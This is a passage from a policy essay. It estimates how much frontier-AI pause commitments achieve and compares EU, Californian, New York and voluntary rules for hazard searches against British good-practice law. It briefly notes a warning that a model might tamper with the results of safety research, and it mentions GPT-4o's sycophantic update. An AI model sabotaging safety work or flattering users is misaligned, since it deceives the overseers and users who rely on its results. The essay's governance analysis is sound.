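These numbers may overstate the delay's benefit. Staff cannot test a model that doesn't exist, so they would have to search earlier models, study the training system or build better tests. Much of their work will also go into safeguards rather than searching. If the time produces no new findings and no better protection, the delay may achieve little more than the two or three days. Discussing earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.

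The estimate may be better evidence of the sacrifice than of the benefit. If a six-week delay sets research back by only a few days, a developer will find it hard to argue that the delay is grossly disproportionate. Anthropic's commercial loss could be larger. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But OpenAI's similar step reduces that loss, and a company that waits to start training can use some of its computers for other work.

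Critics who want more time for the world to prepare are right to care about the two or three days. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A six-week search could be worthwhile and still do almost nothing towards that.

Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find that superintelligence would be delayed by only 37 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only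 slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer grossly inadequate.

Fourteen days could be more useful for finding hazards than these forecasts suggest. One team would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing hazard in that time, and ten teams with no overlap would have about a 63 per cent chance. But the commitment restricts only one use of the model and includes no promise to run tests. Staff could also still use the model for safety research, although Anthropic warned in its April report that a model might tamper with the results of such work. The company could fix this by keeping the model away from all sensitive work until a stated set of tests is complete, however long that takes. Amodei suggests an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days before a model can help improve its successors.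 Testers needed two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities, which would fit within that period but not within 14 days.

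## What present law, codes and company policies require of the search

The laws of the EU, California and New York contain no equivalent of the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests. They do set other requirements for hazard searches, as do voluntary codes and the companies' own policies. If a regulator accepted some of these requirements as relevant good practice, developers could follow them instead of doing most of the arithmetic about starting chances and find rates.

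### What good practice settles

HSE's inspectors usually judge a duty-holder against relevant good practice. Whoever established that practice has already considered risk and cost, so inspectors expect the duty-holder to weigh them explicitly only where no such practice clearly fits. HSE adds that following good practice removes the need for this weighing but not the legal duty.

In its guidance for inspectors, HSE (2025) calls good practice "the minimum compliance standard" and lists its sources as approved codes of practice, HSE's own guidance, recognised standards and industry practice. Approved codes have the most force. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE until 2008, warned that courts will find against anyone prosecuted who has not followed an approved code, unless they can show that they met their legal duties in another way. Ordinary guidance is optional, but those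 who follow it will normally have done enough to comply with the law. No approved code covers the testing of frontier models.

Industry practice is a weaker guide because, as HSE warns, even a universal practice may fall short. A sound practice can also become inadequate when new technology makes a higher standard reasonably practicable. Automated auditing at less than a dollar a run could make it inadequate for a developer to still rely on a few weeks of manual testing.

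HSE's 2025 guidance notes that some hazards at sites whose operators must submit a written safety case may have no good practice to follow, and that most guidance for onshore industries deals inadequately with risks to the public. Frontier AI is more like those sites than an ordinary workshop, because its hazards are unusual and the public would suffer most of the harm.

An incomplete practice can still be a starting point. When a company builds a new installation, HSE starts with an option it knows to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and weighs further measures against that. A developer planning the search for its next model could do the same, if there is an accepted search to start from.

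### The texts in December 2026

Five texts might require developers to search for hazards. The EU's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models. The Paris Call is a declaration that several governments and AI companies signed in November 2026.

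| Text | What it requires of the search | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A method: state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Applies to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Methods, an example of how much time is enough, and disclosure to the regulator | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| SB 53 | Disclosure of the developer's approach, and keeping to it | Took effect in January 2026 |
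| RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Paris Call | Support for outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Voluntary, signed in November 2026 |

None of these laws, codes or policies requires a search to achieve a particular result, such as finding a set share of planted hazards, or specifies how much effort developers must put into it.

### The EU's law and code

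Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Like the research duty in section 6(2) of the British Act, Article 55 does not mention cost.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing the Code is optional, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

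Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks, using sources such as past incidents and information about similar models. It then keeps only the systemic ones, meaning those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

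A signatory must consider privacy, among other subjects, so someone compiling the list might well think of a model that unmasks anonymous writers. But the developer could drop this hazard if it decided that weaker models could unmask them just as well.

For each risk that remains, the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". HSE asks for less from someone following good practice, because good practice need only be established. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but the purpose of this testing is to understand a risk already on the list. A tester exploring a model's hacking skills may come across something unrelated, but the Code doesn't require anyone to spend time looking outside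 the listed risks.

The appendices reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* require testers to at least match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the tools and software that the developer expects people to use with the model.

It is sensible for a developer to test with the methods a misuser would use, but making only as many attempts as the misuser provides little reassurance. Suppose that a gang can make 2,000 attempts, and that the developer also makes 2,000 and all fail. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, which would give the gang a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin that takes under-elicitation into account, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

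The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. The Code introduces this figure with "for example", so it is not a minimum, and a developer could argue that a particular test needs less time. Twenty business days is still far more than the week or less that some testers had with o3.

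The Code requires only "adequate" staffing during the twenty business days (four weeks). At the find rate in the earlier search example, one team would have an 18 per cent chance of finding an existing hazard in that time, while ten teams with no overlap would have an 86 per cent chance. A time requirement therefore does little to determine the amount of searching unless it also specifies how many people should take part.

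Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially. A signatory that cannot find any, despite an early effort such as a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning where available and the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay the evaluators from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days.

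The requirement for outside testing before release has a second exception, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on lightweight capability tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be "no known differences" in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse. A developer could meet the second condition on tendencies simply by not looking for differences. The Code counters this by requiring the developer to identify risks first and to leave a wide margin for uncertainty. But GPT-4o's sycophantic update looked fine in OpenAI's usual tests, and an outside tester might have noticed what those tests did not measure.

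The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. HSE disregards a duty-holder's size and finances when judging reasonable practicability, so it would not make that allowance.

### California and New York

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the risks from internal use. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

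California therefore lets each developer decide how much to search, then holds it to that decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

This could discourage precise promises. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise of 78 team-weeks of searching by carrying out only 40 than to show that it broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. The fine is also small. At $100,000 a team-week, stopping at 40 would save the developer $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum fine for one violation. Disclosure is still useful, because outsiders can compare what developers say they did, and a developer that did much less than its rivals would have to explain why.

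The law covers only catastrophic risks, broadly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. So a developer could comply without considering whether stalkers might use its model.

The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban implied a duty to search, since a developer can hardly judge whether a risk is unreasonable without looking for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended version relies mainly on published frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents.

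Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### The Paris Call and other voluntary agreements

Governments and companies agreed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including the UK's, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

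Developers that signed promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first qualification is reasonable, since a trivial update may not need outside testing. The second removes nearly all of the obligation, because a developer whose existing practice is to allow no outside evaluation could continue it.

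The signatories also promised to disclose "known risks", but this requires nothing of a developer that has not looked for any. Developers only "recognize" the importance of rigorous internal red-teaming, and the text does not specify what would make it rigorous.

The Call may matter more in future, because its signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, backed by independent evaluation. The official French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. If a British regulator set a standard for hazard searches, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have promised to follow it.

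Google and Meta did sign an earlier agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An audit can check that a developer ran the tests it planned, but the developer may still have planned too little testing.

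A week before the accord, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Many of these leaders evidently did not think voluntary promises were enough.

### What companies promise to look for

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored them against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The section on risk identification covers the treatment of known risks, open-ended red-teaming for unknown ones, and risk modelling.

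The median score for risk identification was 16 per cent. A company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 47 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do much more open-ended testing than its policy promises. The assessors checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also involved judgement, and two of the assessors, Campos and Papadatos, had helped to write the benchmark. A score of 16 per cent shows that an outsider who reads the policy learns very little about what the company must do to find an unlisted hazard, but it does not show that the company searches badly.

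Company policies cover fairly consistent categories of danger. Eleven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* name biological or chemical weapons, and none lists flattery or identifying anonymous writers.

Many of the promises also leave companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors'. If each company accepts whatever risk the others already create, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

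Companies can rewrite their policies too. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic's 2026 switch from compute thresholds to regular risk reports is harder to judge. Reports on a fixed schedule can catch improvements that involve little extra training, but they may miss sudden ones between reports.

Developers made some of the most important promises of 2026 outside these policies. Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay the company's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, and Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators under separate agreements. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but that requirement does not cover promises the developer never writes into the framework.

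### Whether this is relevant good practice

The EU Code arguably already amounts to good practice. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from developers, civil society and other specialists, so the Code reflects more than what companies wanted to do. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's own page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. It also quotes the Commission as calling the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act, which is close to what HSE does when it accepts a practice as sufficient.

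Others have begun to treat the Code as a standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the Code's elicitation requirements to assess eight companies, including three from China. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight in American negligence cases because courts ask what practice was reasonable.

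The companies' own policies would be much harder to defend as good practice. Each company writes its own policy, can change it within months and rarely says how much searching it will do. Agreement between the policies proves little, since all twelve could omit the same hazard. If a regulator accepted whatever the companies had promised, a company could lower the legal standard by promising less.

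The Code also has weaknesses. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it, and no British regulator has accepted the Code as showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The Code could also become outdated quickly. The experts who chaired the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. If models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, they would grow about a hundredfold over two years. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods should keep the Code from becoming obsolete, but developers and regulators may disagree about what the state of the art is at a given time.

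A British court or regulator could reasonably treat parts of the Code as a minimum standard for the dangers it names. A developer that tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but did so without serious elicitation or without trying to find an outside evaluator, would be doing less than its main competitors have agreed to. It should have to show that it achieved the same protection another way, much as an employer must when it departs from an approved code.

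The Code does not determine how many people should search, or for how long after the first 20 business days. A developer that wants to stop then must weigh the burden of searching for another week against the hazards it might find.

Developers have hardly any practice to follow for hazards outside the listed risks. Suppose a developer complies with the Code in full, tests for weapons and cyberattacks for four weeks with good outside evaluators, and releases the model that unmasks anonymous writers. It could cite the Code if someone accused it of neglecting biological weapons, but not if a stalking victim asked why nobody had spent £50,000 on a week of tests with anonymous writing.
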